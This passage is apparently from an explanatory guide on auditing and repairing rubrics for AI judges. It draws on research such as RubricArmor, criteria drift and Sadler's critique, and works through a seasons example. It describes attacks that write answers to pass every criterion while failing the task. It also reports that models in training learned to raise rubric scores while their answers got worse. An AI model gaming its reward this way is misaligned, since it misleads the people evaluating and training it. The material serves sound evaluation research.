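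The seasons rubric is still vulnerable to a similar attack after all its repairs. If an attacker adds "In winter the Moon blocks some of the sunlight" to Answer C, it still earns 8 out of 8, because no criterion penalises a false claim about the Moon.

The verified fool rate can be too low or too high. Roy and colleagues call it a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits. But when they checked the verifier against three human annotators, only 72.7% of the exploits it reported were genuine by majority vote. If the same precision applied to their own rubrics, which had an average verified fool rate of 46.4%, the true rate of successful attacks would be about 34%.

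Some specific rubrics have been easier to exploit than less specific ones, possibly because concrete wording gives an attacker a precise target. An auditor therefore can't assume that clearer wording makes a criterion safer.

### Rewording the criteria

Next, the auditor rewords each criterion, trying to keep its meaning the same, and has the same judge score the same answers again. One seasons criterion deducts two points if an answer "gives being nearer to the Sun as a reason for summer". The auditor might reword this as "says that summer comes when the Earth is nearer to the Sun". But Answer A says that the tilt brings one *hemisphere* nearer, so a literal judge would deduct the points under the original wording but not under the new one, and Answer A's score would rise from 3 to 5. The auditor then knows that the criterion should state whether it covers claims about one hemisphere as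 well as claims about the whole Earth.

Roy and colleagues had a model write five versions of each criterion and measured how similarly the versions ranked the answers. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the method that produced the rubric. AgentEval produced the most stable criteria, but they were very generic and applied slightly more often to prompts from another dataset than to prompts from their own. Stable scores may therefore come from criteria that are too general to capture what a task needs. A criterion that strictly requires the term "axial tilt" would also produce stable scores, as long as each version kept the term.

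### Judging without the rubric

In the last step, people or strong judges choose the better of two answers without seeing the criteria, and the auditor looks for pairs where the rubric gives the other answer a higher score. Most readers would presumably prefer Answer B, but the original seasons draft scores Answer A six points higher. The auditor can trace those six points through the verdicts to the keyword, the count of facts and the bundled criterion.

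Because AI judges are biased, human choices are the better standard here, but they don't settle every conflict. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for safety limits and other firm rules from their method, since these rules sometimes have to override what people prefer.

The comparison also shows whether the judge benefits from a rubric at all. Roy and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers from four datasets of human preferences. The smallest of their three judges, Qwen3-32B, did worse with their rubrics than with no rubric, even when it used the version they had selected for accuracy. The result is specific to that combination of rubric and judge, so an auditor who changes the judge has to repeat the comparison.

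### What the tests find together

Roy and colleagues ran all their tests on rubrics from six methods: Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ, AgentEval and their own, PReMISE. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Accuracy is how often judges using the rubric chose the answer people preferred.

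| Method | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Successful attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No method did best on every test. Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy and resisted attacks best, but judges agreed least when using its criteria. Attacks succeeded most often against Inverse CAI, which had the second-highest agreement. On one of the four datasets, its agreement reached 0.81 while 69% of attacks succeeded. High agreement is therefore no evidence that a rubric is hard to exploit.

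Structure was also a poor guide to accuracy. AutoRule passed barely two of the five structural checks on average but was more accurate than PReMISE, which passed more than four. Six methods are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the weak link between the number of faults and human disagreement in RIFT's April data. An auditor can find faults by reading the criteria but needs the scoring steps to learn how much those faults matter.

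The repairs Roy and colleagues tried are further evidence that the tests measure different things. Keeping only criteria that usually favoured the answer people preferred raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, but attacks still succeeded 43.2% of the time. Rewriting criteria to block known exploits reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.9%. Agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers dropped the requirement to preserve agreement, the attack success rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

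## Revising a rubric and testing the revision

An audit usually finds bad answers that score well, and each can prompt a revision. The writer identifies the fault that gave the answer a high score, changes as few criteria as possible, and then scores the new answer together with all the old ones. For example, Answer D, which puts the December summer in the northern half, scored above Answer B because of a fault in the weights. Adding one deduction fixed this without changing the other scores.

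The writer should identify the fault before editing the rubric. If the judge misread a sound criterion, the rubric doesn't need to change, and having the judge score the answer several times can help show whether that happened. Changing few criteria makes it easier to trace a change in scores to its cause. Rescoring old answers after each revision helps show whether something that used to work has broken, as regression tests do in software. The old answers should include good ones, because a revised rubric can catch a bad answer simply by being too strict.

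Some bad answers aren't worth changing the rubric for. Answer C still gets full marks with the false claim about the Moon added. A deduction for that claim would take only one line, but covering every possible false claim this way would take an endless list. It makes more sense to revise the rubric for errors that real answers make or that would do serious harm.

### An automated version

RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, runs a similar cycle without a person. It starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the user's request alone. In the attack step, a model that can see the criteria writes a complete answer meant to pass all of them and still fail the task, and it describes the defect. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

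1. A verifier, which grades one criterion at a time, gives the answer full marks.
2. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.

In the repair step, a model makes the smallest change to the criteria that would catch this defect and similar ones. RubricArmor accepts the new version if two further conditions hold:

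1. The verifier now fails the bad answer on at least one criterion.
2. A reviewer, which sees the verdicts under both versions, agrees that the new failure comes from a justified change and that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision, which happens for more than half of the rubrics. The rubrics also hardly grow; on JudgeBench, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

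The test for accepting a repair is weaker than the one a careful writer would use. The repairing model has access to earlier attacks and fixes, but the verifier regrades only the newest bad answer. It never grades a good answer, so only the reviewer's reading protects against a repair that is too strict. The repair is also accepted if the bad answer fails just one criterion, so with equal weights and an average of 4.66 criteria, an answer with a serious defect could still score almost 0.8.

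### Results

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The table shows how often the better answer got the higher score, with ties counting as half:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 70.11% |
| RubricArmor, attacker only describes possible defects | 71.69% |
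| RubricArmor, attacker writes a passing answer without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Best rival (refined by comparing strong answers) | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The second and third rows are ablations, which remove part of a method to see what that part contributes. When the attacker only describes defects, the method amounts to asking a model to criticise its own rubric. This helped little on average, and on one set it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. A writer who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric should therefore also ask it for an answer that demonstrates the fault. However, neither ablation used the quality judge, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from having a concrete bad answer and how much comes from checking it.

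RubricArmor did best on seven of the nine sets. Two of its largest leads over the best rival were on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding questions, where the percentages are consistent with sets of only 90 and 73 pairs. At those sizes, the leads of 6.7 and 5.5 points amount to six and four pairs. On the other seven sets, the average lead was 2.3 points.

The gain also depends on the model that writes the rubrics. Across five models, RubricArmor improved JudgeBench accuracy by 0.9 to 11.5 points over rubrics written from the request alone. The main results use the model with the largest gain.

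For the training test, Yang and colleagues trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and evaluated each model with five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. The best rival was slightly ahead on two plain win rates for Qwen2.5-7B, but RubricArmor led once the comparison controlled for length and style. This suggests that its advantage doesn't come from longer answers. The 15 results aren't independent, since several of the measures are versions of the same benchmark, and some margins are tiny (42.4% against 42.2% in one case).

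### Shared blind spots

Every role in RubricArmor except the verifier uses the same model with a different prompt. Suppose this model wrongly attributes summer to the Earth being nearer to the Sun. The attacker would be unlikely to present this explanation as a defect, and the quality judge would probably not confirm it as one. The process would stop after three rounds without a revision, and the rubric would look robust. The same mistake could also damage a good rubric. The attacker might present the correct explanation as an error, the quality judge might agree, and the repair would then penalise answers like B.

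Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can get into the rubric. Their test with five models doesn't address this, because they used the same model for all the roles each time. A quality judge from another developer would probably help, since Peng and colleagues found that the strongest judges mostly made errors on different items. But it would still check only the defect that the attacker describes, and it could agree too readily, as Roy and colleagues' automated verifier did.

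A person should read a sample of the confirmed defects before relying on the repaired rubrics. An expert can also supply wrong answers based on common misconceptions, including ones the model may share.

### Revising during training

RubricArmor finishes before training starts, so it can repair only the faults its attacker finds. The alternative is to revise the rubric during training, when the model's answers show which faults it is exploiting. By then, the model has already begun to learn to exploit them, and each revision takes extra calls to a language model.

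In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with human-written rubrics. At each training step, they pair eight of the current model's answers to a question with eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After duplicates are merged, about eight new criteria are added to the human-written ones for that step.

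They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday requests and tested it on other requests with fixed human rubrics, which contained none of the added criteria. They also used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model:

| Training rubric | Score on human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
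| Human criteria only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus a fixed set of general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, with the previous version | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria drawn from pairs raised the plain win rate by up to 8.6 points over the human rubrics alone. With length controlled, the gain was at most 3.5 points, so part of the improvement may come from longer answers. Training on the human rubrics alone raised the plain win rate by 16.4 points but didn't raise the length-controlled rate, so even carefully written human rubrics may mostly have taught the model to write longer answers.

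*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a small model that searches for sources and writes long research reports. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. Of these criteria, 56% specified what the answer should say, compared with 22% of those a model wrote without searching. The initial criteria remain in use throughout training.

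At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers, including their searches, and proposes new criteria that reward strengths or penalise faults. In a demonstration on one question, which asked for a survey paper, some answers contained Python code. The revised rubric penalised the code, which no one would have thought to forbid in advance, and it became less common.

To keep the list short, the method removes added criteria on which all the answers score the same, then keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. This rule has two weaknesses. If every answer wrongly attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the sun, the method removes a penalty for that error, although the penalty may be needed as soon as one answer gets the cause right. The standard deviation also doesn't distinguish real differences between answers from judge errors, so a criterion that the judge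 scores at random has a very large one. Important requirements are therefore safer among the initial criteria, which this rule never removes.

Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. This effect is small compared with the 11.7 points that reinforcement learning added to DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks, though that gain came from a longer final run. Shao and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu is built on, as both judge and rubric writer. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both jobs and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The model therefore improved despite sharing blind spots with its judge, perhaps because a model that compares several answers can notice faults that it misses when writing one.

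Criteria that follow the model's answers can drift towards whatever the model already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by tying each revision to the meaning of the initial rubric and accepting it only after a semantic review and a test on held-out cases.

### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their criteria in response to the answers they see. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match those marks. The task was to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

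Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often outputs broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants changed earlier grades. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

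Some of this drift improves the rubric. A developer who sees "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" has to decide for the first time whether that is acceptable, and the decision makes the rubric clearer. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the standard was lowered to fit what the model could do. Developers can check a revision by asking whether the new wording would have seemed right before anyone saw the outputs.

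Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since new outputs keep raising new questions. Their study can't show this, because it covered one short task and the participants had little time to repeat the process. But it suggests that a writer should grade a few dozen varied answers before treating a rubric as finished.

Drift also makes scores from different versions of a rubric incomparable. Answer B scored 0.33 under the first seasons draft and 0.75 under the latest version, though the answer hadn't changed. If one model scored 0.70 last month and another scores 0.75 today, the difference may come entirely from a revision. Developers can fix this by storing the answers, numbering the rubric versions, and regrading every answer under the new version before comparing scores. If the rubric changes at every step of training, a rising reward doesn't show that the model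 is improving, so developers also need a fixed test like that of Rezaei and colleagues.

Even after regrading, a rubric revised using only one model's bad answers will catch that model's faults better than another's. A fair comparison requires revising the rubric using answers from all the models, then freezing it for a final test on new answers.

### The repaired seasons rubric

After all its repairs, the seasons rubric has eight criteria, three of them deductions. It still gives Answer A two points for connecting the tilt to summer and two for saying that the halves take turns, although its explanation is false. Instead of patching it again, the writer can replace it with a shorter rubric that puts most of the points on the two things the task asks for and on the most likely error:

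| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that leaning towards the Sun brings a higher Sun or longer days ("more direct sunlight" also counts) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says that December is summer in the southern half of the Earth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Does not blame distance from the Sun | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has at most 150 words (counted by a program) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves no technical term unexplained | 1 | 0 | 1 |
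| **Total** | **12** | **4** | **12** |

The first draft also had 12 points, and it gave Answer A 10 and Answer B 4.

Because the rubric has been rewritten, the old answers need rescoring. Answer C also gets 12, so the rubric no longer rewards it for explaining why the seasons change. This is acceptable if the aim is to test whether a model can give a child a correct explanation. To train a model that already gives good answers, the writer would restore the criterion that rewards explaining why.

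The other problem is more serious. The list of unrelated facts about snow and penguins scores 8, and a blank page scores 5, so both beat Answer A. Both get three points for not blaming distance, even though they give no reason for summer. The smallest fix is to award those points only if the answer gives a reason. The list then falls to 5 and the blank page to 2, while Answers A and B keep their scores. The list still beats Answer A by a point, but it names the right half of the Earth and teaches the child nothing false.

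Answer A now loses seven points for its one mistake about distance, four under the first criterion and three under the third. An answer can fail either criterion without failing the other, so this isn't double counting. Answer B with the false reason added gives the right cause but also gives distance as a cause, while an answer that consists only of "summer comes because the Earth is tilted" omits the right cause but doesn't mention distance. Together, the two criteria deduct more points for a false explanation than for an incomplete one.

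Merging them into one seven-point criterion would remove the apparent double counting, but Answer A would still score 4. Answer B with the false reason would drop from 9 to 5, the same score as the list of facts, even though Answer B contains a correct explanation. If seven points seems too much for one mistake, the writer can instead reduce the third criterion from three points to one. Answer A would then score 4 out of 10, but Answer B with the false reason would score 9, which is generous for an answer that leaves a child with a misconception.

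## What educational assessment shows about the limits of written criteria

The seasons rubric has gone through many revisions, and a new test answer could always make another necessary. Educators have argued for decades about whether such a list can be complete. They use the word "rubric" slightly more narrowly than AI developers do. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, give a common definition of a rubric as a document that lists the criteria for an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor. Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, distinguishes rubrics from checklists and rating scales. By that standard, the seasons rubric is a weighted checklist, because an answer either meets each criterion or doesn't.

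### Too specific, too general, too long

James Popham, an assessment specialist at UCLA, argued in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) that most classroom rubrics did nothing to improve teaching. Some were too specific. One test required pupils to study a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and identify which materials had to be invented before such bottles could be widely used. Its criteria covered only that picture, so pupils could not learn from them how to approach another task. Other rubrics were so general that they labelled answers good without defining what made them good. Many were too long for busy teachers to use. Popham recommended three to five criteria, each describing a part of the skill that a teacher can teach.

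He admitted that specific, detailed criteria make scorers more likely to agree, but he would choose usefulness for teaching over agreement if the two conflicted. Someone scoring answers with an AI judge may reasonably choose agreement. The criterion "Says that December is summer in the southern half of the Earth" is completely task-specific, which is why any judge can apply it. The complaint about length also applies less, since lack of time doesn't stop an AI judge from reading a long rubric, though Peng and colleagues found that judging several criteria at once can make the judge less accurate.

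Another of Popham's complaints applies better to AI. He wrote that teachers often mistake the test for the skill and drill pupils in one solution instead of teaching them to solve problems. Developers who train a model on thousands of questions, each with its own rubric, reduce the risk that it memorizes one solution. But the model can still pick up a habit that most of the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, for example, learned to write answers nearly three times as long.

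Popham's own model rubric, for drawing a graph, shows how hard it is to write scoring levels that cover every case. It gives three points if the graph is completely accurate and all its labels are appropriate, two if both are almost right, and one if the graph is inaccurate and fewer than half the labels are appropriate. A graph with wrong data and perfect labels doesn't fit any of these levels.

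According to Aich and colleagues' summary, Brookhart stresses that criteria should be clear, focused, substantive and suited to their purpose. Much of the disagreement about specific criteria comes from differences in purpose, because a criterion can be excellent for scoring one answer and useless for teaching a skill.

The levels within each criterion are also hard to write. Grant Wiggins, quoted in *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics*, thought it lazy to describe poor work as having less of what good work has, because poor work has features of its own. A poor explanation of the seasons often blames distance from the Sun, and a scale from "very clear" to "unclear" would not capture that. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common structural design features of rubrics that may represent a threat to validity*, object to the usual grid, in which every criterion has the same number of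 levels. If a question about the seasons asks for a hemisphere, an answer names either the right one or the wrong one, so a four-level grid would force the rubric's writer to invent two levels in between.

### What rubrics do for agreement

The best-known review of the research is Jonsson and Svingby (2007). *What Is a Rubric?* quotes its conclusion that rubrics can make the scoring of performance more reliable, especially if markers score each criterion separately, the criteria are specific to the topic, and the rubric comes with sample answers, training for the markers, or both. This gives no reason to expect a vague rubric to make untrained markers' scoring much more reliable.

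Reddy and Andrade also found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways, but they called for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity. Official guidance has sometimes expressed more confidence. *Mark My Words* quotes a 2006 British code of practice, under which clear and accessible information about assessment was expected to minimise inconsistent marking. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, gives several reasons for doubt: each marker has to interpret the written standards, many markers don't use them, and researchers have documented plenty of inconsistency.

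Agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about the criteria. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, reports that markers often give a piece of work the same grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. He attributes this partly to addition, because many combinations of marks add up to a middling total and very few to a high or low one. If two judges tossed a coin for each of six one-point criteria, their totals would be within a point of each other 61% of the time, but they would agree on all six criteria less than 2% of the time. An auditor should therefore measure agreement on each criterion as well as on the total.

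### Sadler's argument that no list is complete

Sadler's main claim is that scoring by preset criteria would give many pieces of work a different grade from a good overall judgment, even if every marker worked without error. He limits this claim to open tasks such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, where very different responses can be equally good. He excludes tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as a technical solution judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

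Any list of criteria for an open task is only a sample of those that could apply. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler refers to a collection of more than 50 taken from published lists, and even that was incomplete. Some essays will have an important merit or fault that the chosen criteria miss. A marker who notices one must either ignore it or break the promise to students that only the listed criteria would count.

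Sadler argues that a longer list doesn't solve the problem, because criteria that seem distinct in the abstract overlap when a marker applies them. The earlier criteria may already cover everything the last few refer to. Some qualities are also hard to put into words. Experts recognise them from experience, and newcomers learn them by working alongside experts.

Scoring each criterion separately also leaves out how qualities combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and any of these combinations could matter more or less than its members do separately. The seasons rubric already needed a rule for one combination, under which an answer earns points for not blaming distance only if it offers some reason for summer.

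Sadler proposes two tests of whether a list is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, or a mediocre one that does. The latest seasons rubric fails both. Consider this new answer:

"A torch pointed straight down at a table makes a small, bright patch. If you tip the torch, the same light spreads out and gets weaker. In December the southern half of the Earth leans towards the Sun, so the sunlight there is packed into smaller patches, and it's summer."

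This is arguably a better explanation than Answer B's, and a child can try it at home. But it doesn't mention a higher Sun, longer days or more direct sunlight, so a literal judge would give it 8 out of 12, compared with 12 for Answer B. A more generous judge would score them equally but still give no points for the experiment. For the other test, adding "Only a stupid child would need to ask this" to Answer B would leave its score at 12.

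The rubric's writer can easily close both gaps by accepting any correct account of why the light is stronger and deducting points for insulting the reader. Wiggins makes much the same observation and concludes that the criteria are wrong if a student can score high on all of them and still do the task badly. Sadler would reply that the repaired list is still a sample of the possible criteria, so someone can find another gap.

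Results from automated rubric repair are consistent with Sadler's view but don't prove it. Roy and colleagues gave a model several kinds of repair to choose from, including caps on the score and rules that stop strength on one point from making up for failure on another. After the main round of repairs, more than a third of attacks still succeeded. Better repairs might block more, but this result gives no reason to expect a few rounds of revision to produce a complete rubric for open-ended answers.

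### How strong is the case against rubrics?

Sadler based his observations on conversations with academics and gives no figures for how often the problems occur. His evidence is enough to show that the problems exist, since one excellent essay that scores badly proves that a list of criteria is incomplete. It can't show that such essays are common, or that a particular rubric does more harm than good.

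AI evaluation provides some of the missing evidence. Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift, in which people discover criteria as they grade, much as Sadler describes. Developers can act on such discoveries more freely than teachers, who have promised students that the criteria will stay the same.

Sadler's preference for overall judgment is harder to defend. He calls it "truer" because it can take in more of the work and more of the ways its qualities combine, but it can also take in more that is irrelevant. He acknowledges that markers grow more lenient or severe as they go on, that they let one essay influence the mark for the next, and that some are biased by ethnicity or gender. He also accepts that the only check on an overall grade is other people's judgments. This matters less for AI evaluations with a known correct answer, but many of the tasks developers use rubrics for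 have none.

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) is the most systematic reply to critics of rubrics. Panadero and Jonsson collected 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications, sorted them into six themes and looked for the evidence behind each. With few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many critics also had a narrow idea of rubrics, often assuming that teachers use them only for high-stakes tests or final grades.

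The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* goes further and concludes that most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics formatively, to help students improve their work before anyone grades it. This is a reasonable defence of classroom rubrics, but it largely doesn't apply to AI judges. In published comparisons of models, the judge's scores serve as final grades. In training, the score does guide improvement, but the model receives only a number, with no teacher to explain which criteria it missed or notice that it has misunderstood the point.

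Panadero and Jonsson's review also can't settle Sadler's claim that preset lists of criteria are incomplete, because the case for that claim depends more on examples than on statistics. Their demand for evidence is a stronger objection to claims about how rubrics affect students.

### Writing to the rubric

The best-known claim of that kind is that students who know the criteria aim at them instead of at good work. Kohn, in *The Trouble with Rubrics*, accepts that a teacher might find a rubric useful as one of several sources early in planning a unit. He objects to giving it to students as a guide for their work. Ellison, in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, describes a similar worry among critics that rubrics encourage strategic compliance.

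*Transparency in Assessment* (2019), an editorial introducing research on explicit criteria in education, notes that there has been little empirical research on their supposed harms. It does mention signs that students given explicit criteria may care more about performing well and less about learning. Students also have reasons not to focus only on the rubric, such as interest in the subject or a wish to please a teacher who values originality.

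The evidence for this objection is weak in classrooms but strong in language model training. In training experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, and by others, models learned to raise their rubric scores while their answers got worse by other measures. The damage varies with the criteria and the judge.

The comparison between students and models is limited because a student usually reads the rubric, while a model in training usually sees only the question and learns from the scores. Hiding the criteria might stop a student from writing to them, but a model can still learn to do so through its scores.

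### One overall mark or several separate ones

Markers using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately, while those using a holistic rubric give one mark for the whole. According to the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario's guide to rubrics (HEQCO, 2020), analytic rubrics are often more accurate for identifying an individual student's strengths and needs. Holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments of whole populations. A developer who wants to know which criteria a model fails is identifying an individual's strengths and needs, while one who only wants to rank ten models is closer to assessing a population.

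Human markers often don't follow the analytic method as written. Sadler says they rarely reread a work for each criterion, because this would take too long. They form an overall view while noting particular strengths and faults, then fill in the separate marks afterwards. If the total differs from the grade they think is right, many adjust the separate marks until it matches. A 1963 study that Sadler quotes found beginners choosing the total first and then dividing it among the criteria.

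An AI judge can score each criterion separately, which these markers only appear to do. Autorubric, for example, sends each criterion to the judge in its own call, so the judge can't adjust one verdict to fit another. But this also removes an informal safeguard. A teacher using the first seasons draft would probably notice that Answer A is wrong and find a way not to give it 10 out of 12, whereas an AI judge that applies each criterion faithfully gives it that score. A rubric that has worked well for teachers may therefore have depended on their willingness to overrule it, and it needs testing again before an AI judge uses it.

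Experiments with AI judges don't consistently favour either method. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on overall ratings from a judge that had read all the criteria worked better than training on a weighted sum. On RubricBench, however, GPT-5.1 picked the better answer far more often with a human-written rubric than without one, even though the rubric's criteria were preset, like those Sadler criticised.

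That result doesn't refute Sadler, because he compared preset criteria with expert judgment, and GPT-5.1 without a rubric did barely better than chance on these deceptive pairs. The result suggests that written criteria help most when the judge's own impression is poor. The overall ratings in the medical experiment also relied on written criteria, so they support letting the judge combine the criteria rather than dropping them.

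### The halo effect

One reason to score criteria separately is the halo effect, in which a single impression influences judgments that should be independent. Sadler uses the term for the influence of things outside the work, such as knowing that a student is diligent or cooperative. An impression from the work itself can have the same effect. Suppose a judge likes Answer A's fluent style and so also credits its explanation of summer and its use of scientific terms. The judge has reacted to only one quality, but the answer's score under the latest rubric rises from 4 to 9.

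Separate criteria don't automatically prevent this. Sadler points out that analytic marking still depends on human judgment, so there is little reason to expect judgments on individual criteria to be free of the biases that affect an overall judgment. If the same impression affects the score on every criterion, the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The halo effect is hard to detect from scores alone. Marks for clarity and accuracy may rise and fall together because the judge has a halo bias, because the criteria overlap, or because good writers tend to be good at both. An auditor can't distinguish these causes using the overlap statistics described earlier. A better test is to change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. For example, an auditor could rewrite Answer B in a more polished style without changing its facts, and check that the verdict on the December summer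 stays the same.

Fan and Yoon's deletion experiment comes close to such a test. A good impression from the rest of the answer may explain some of the credit that remained after they removed the required content. But that credit has other possible explanations, such as a loose reading of the criterion, so the experiment doesn't measure the halo effect.

Judging each criterion in a separate call makes it harder for one verdict to influence the next. It doesn't remove a halo effect from the answer itself, because the judge reads the same fluent text every time. A developer could reduce this effect by showing the judge only the passage relevant to the criterion, but would then have to choose the passage correctly.

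### What examiners do when the rubric runs out

Examiners supplement written rubrics with sample answers, training, discussion and overall judgment because they don't expect a rubric to settle every case. An AI judge can have some version of each of these supplements.

Sample answers show markers what each level looks like. ETS's guidance on scoring written answers covers selecting samples in a principled way, including atypical responses, and assigning each one a consensus score. For the seasons question, the torch experiment would make a good atypical sample because it deserves full marks and the criteria could easily lead a judge to give it fewer. Answer B with the added insult would also be useful, because the criteria could easily lead a judge to give it more marks than it deserves.

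AI judges can read such samples in their prompts. The gain in Rao and Callison-Burch's test was modest, so samples are unlikely to make up for a bad rubric. Roy and colleagues also use examples to repair criteria. Their repair model receives answers that the judge accepted or rejected, both rightly and wrongly, along with borderline cases. It can then add examples of answers that seem to deserve credit but don't. Roy and colleagues limit a revised criterion to 150 words and two clauses against gaming, to stop criteria from growing with each repair.

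**Training** gives human markers practice with sample answers before they score real ones. Some studies report that it improves agreement, while others find only a marginal effect. It can make a marker more consistent over time without removing the differences between markers. Automatic prompt tuning, a rough equivalent for AI judges, was no more dependable in Dev and colleagues' study.

In a **moderation meeting**, markers compare their grades for the same work and discuss the differences. AI models can also consider one another's reasons, as two models did for the hard cases in *RubricEval*. Discussion can settle a disputed reading of a criterion, but it may not reveal a misconception that the models share. Markers who all learned the same standard can also share a misconception, though one of them may know the subject well enough to object.

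An overall mark can reveal that the criteria have missed something, as long as it isn't added to the total. Sadler warns that adding a criterion called "overall assessment" counts the other criteria twice. The audit avoids this by comparing rubric scores with judgments made without the rubric. That comparison might expose the torch answer, and also the insult, which hardly any sensible reader would ignore.

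An AI judge may lack the experience that lets an expert recognise qualities nobody has put into words. Abdoli and colleagues explained the weaker results on cultural questions about Arabic in this way. If they are right, sample answers might convey some of a native speaker's sense of what sounds natural, but native speakers would still have to choose the samples and decide how to score an expression unlike any in the samples.
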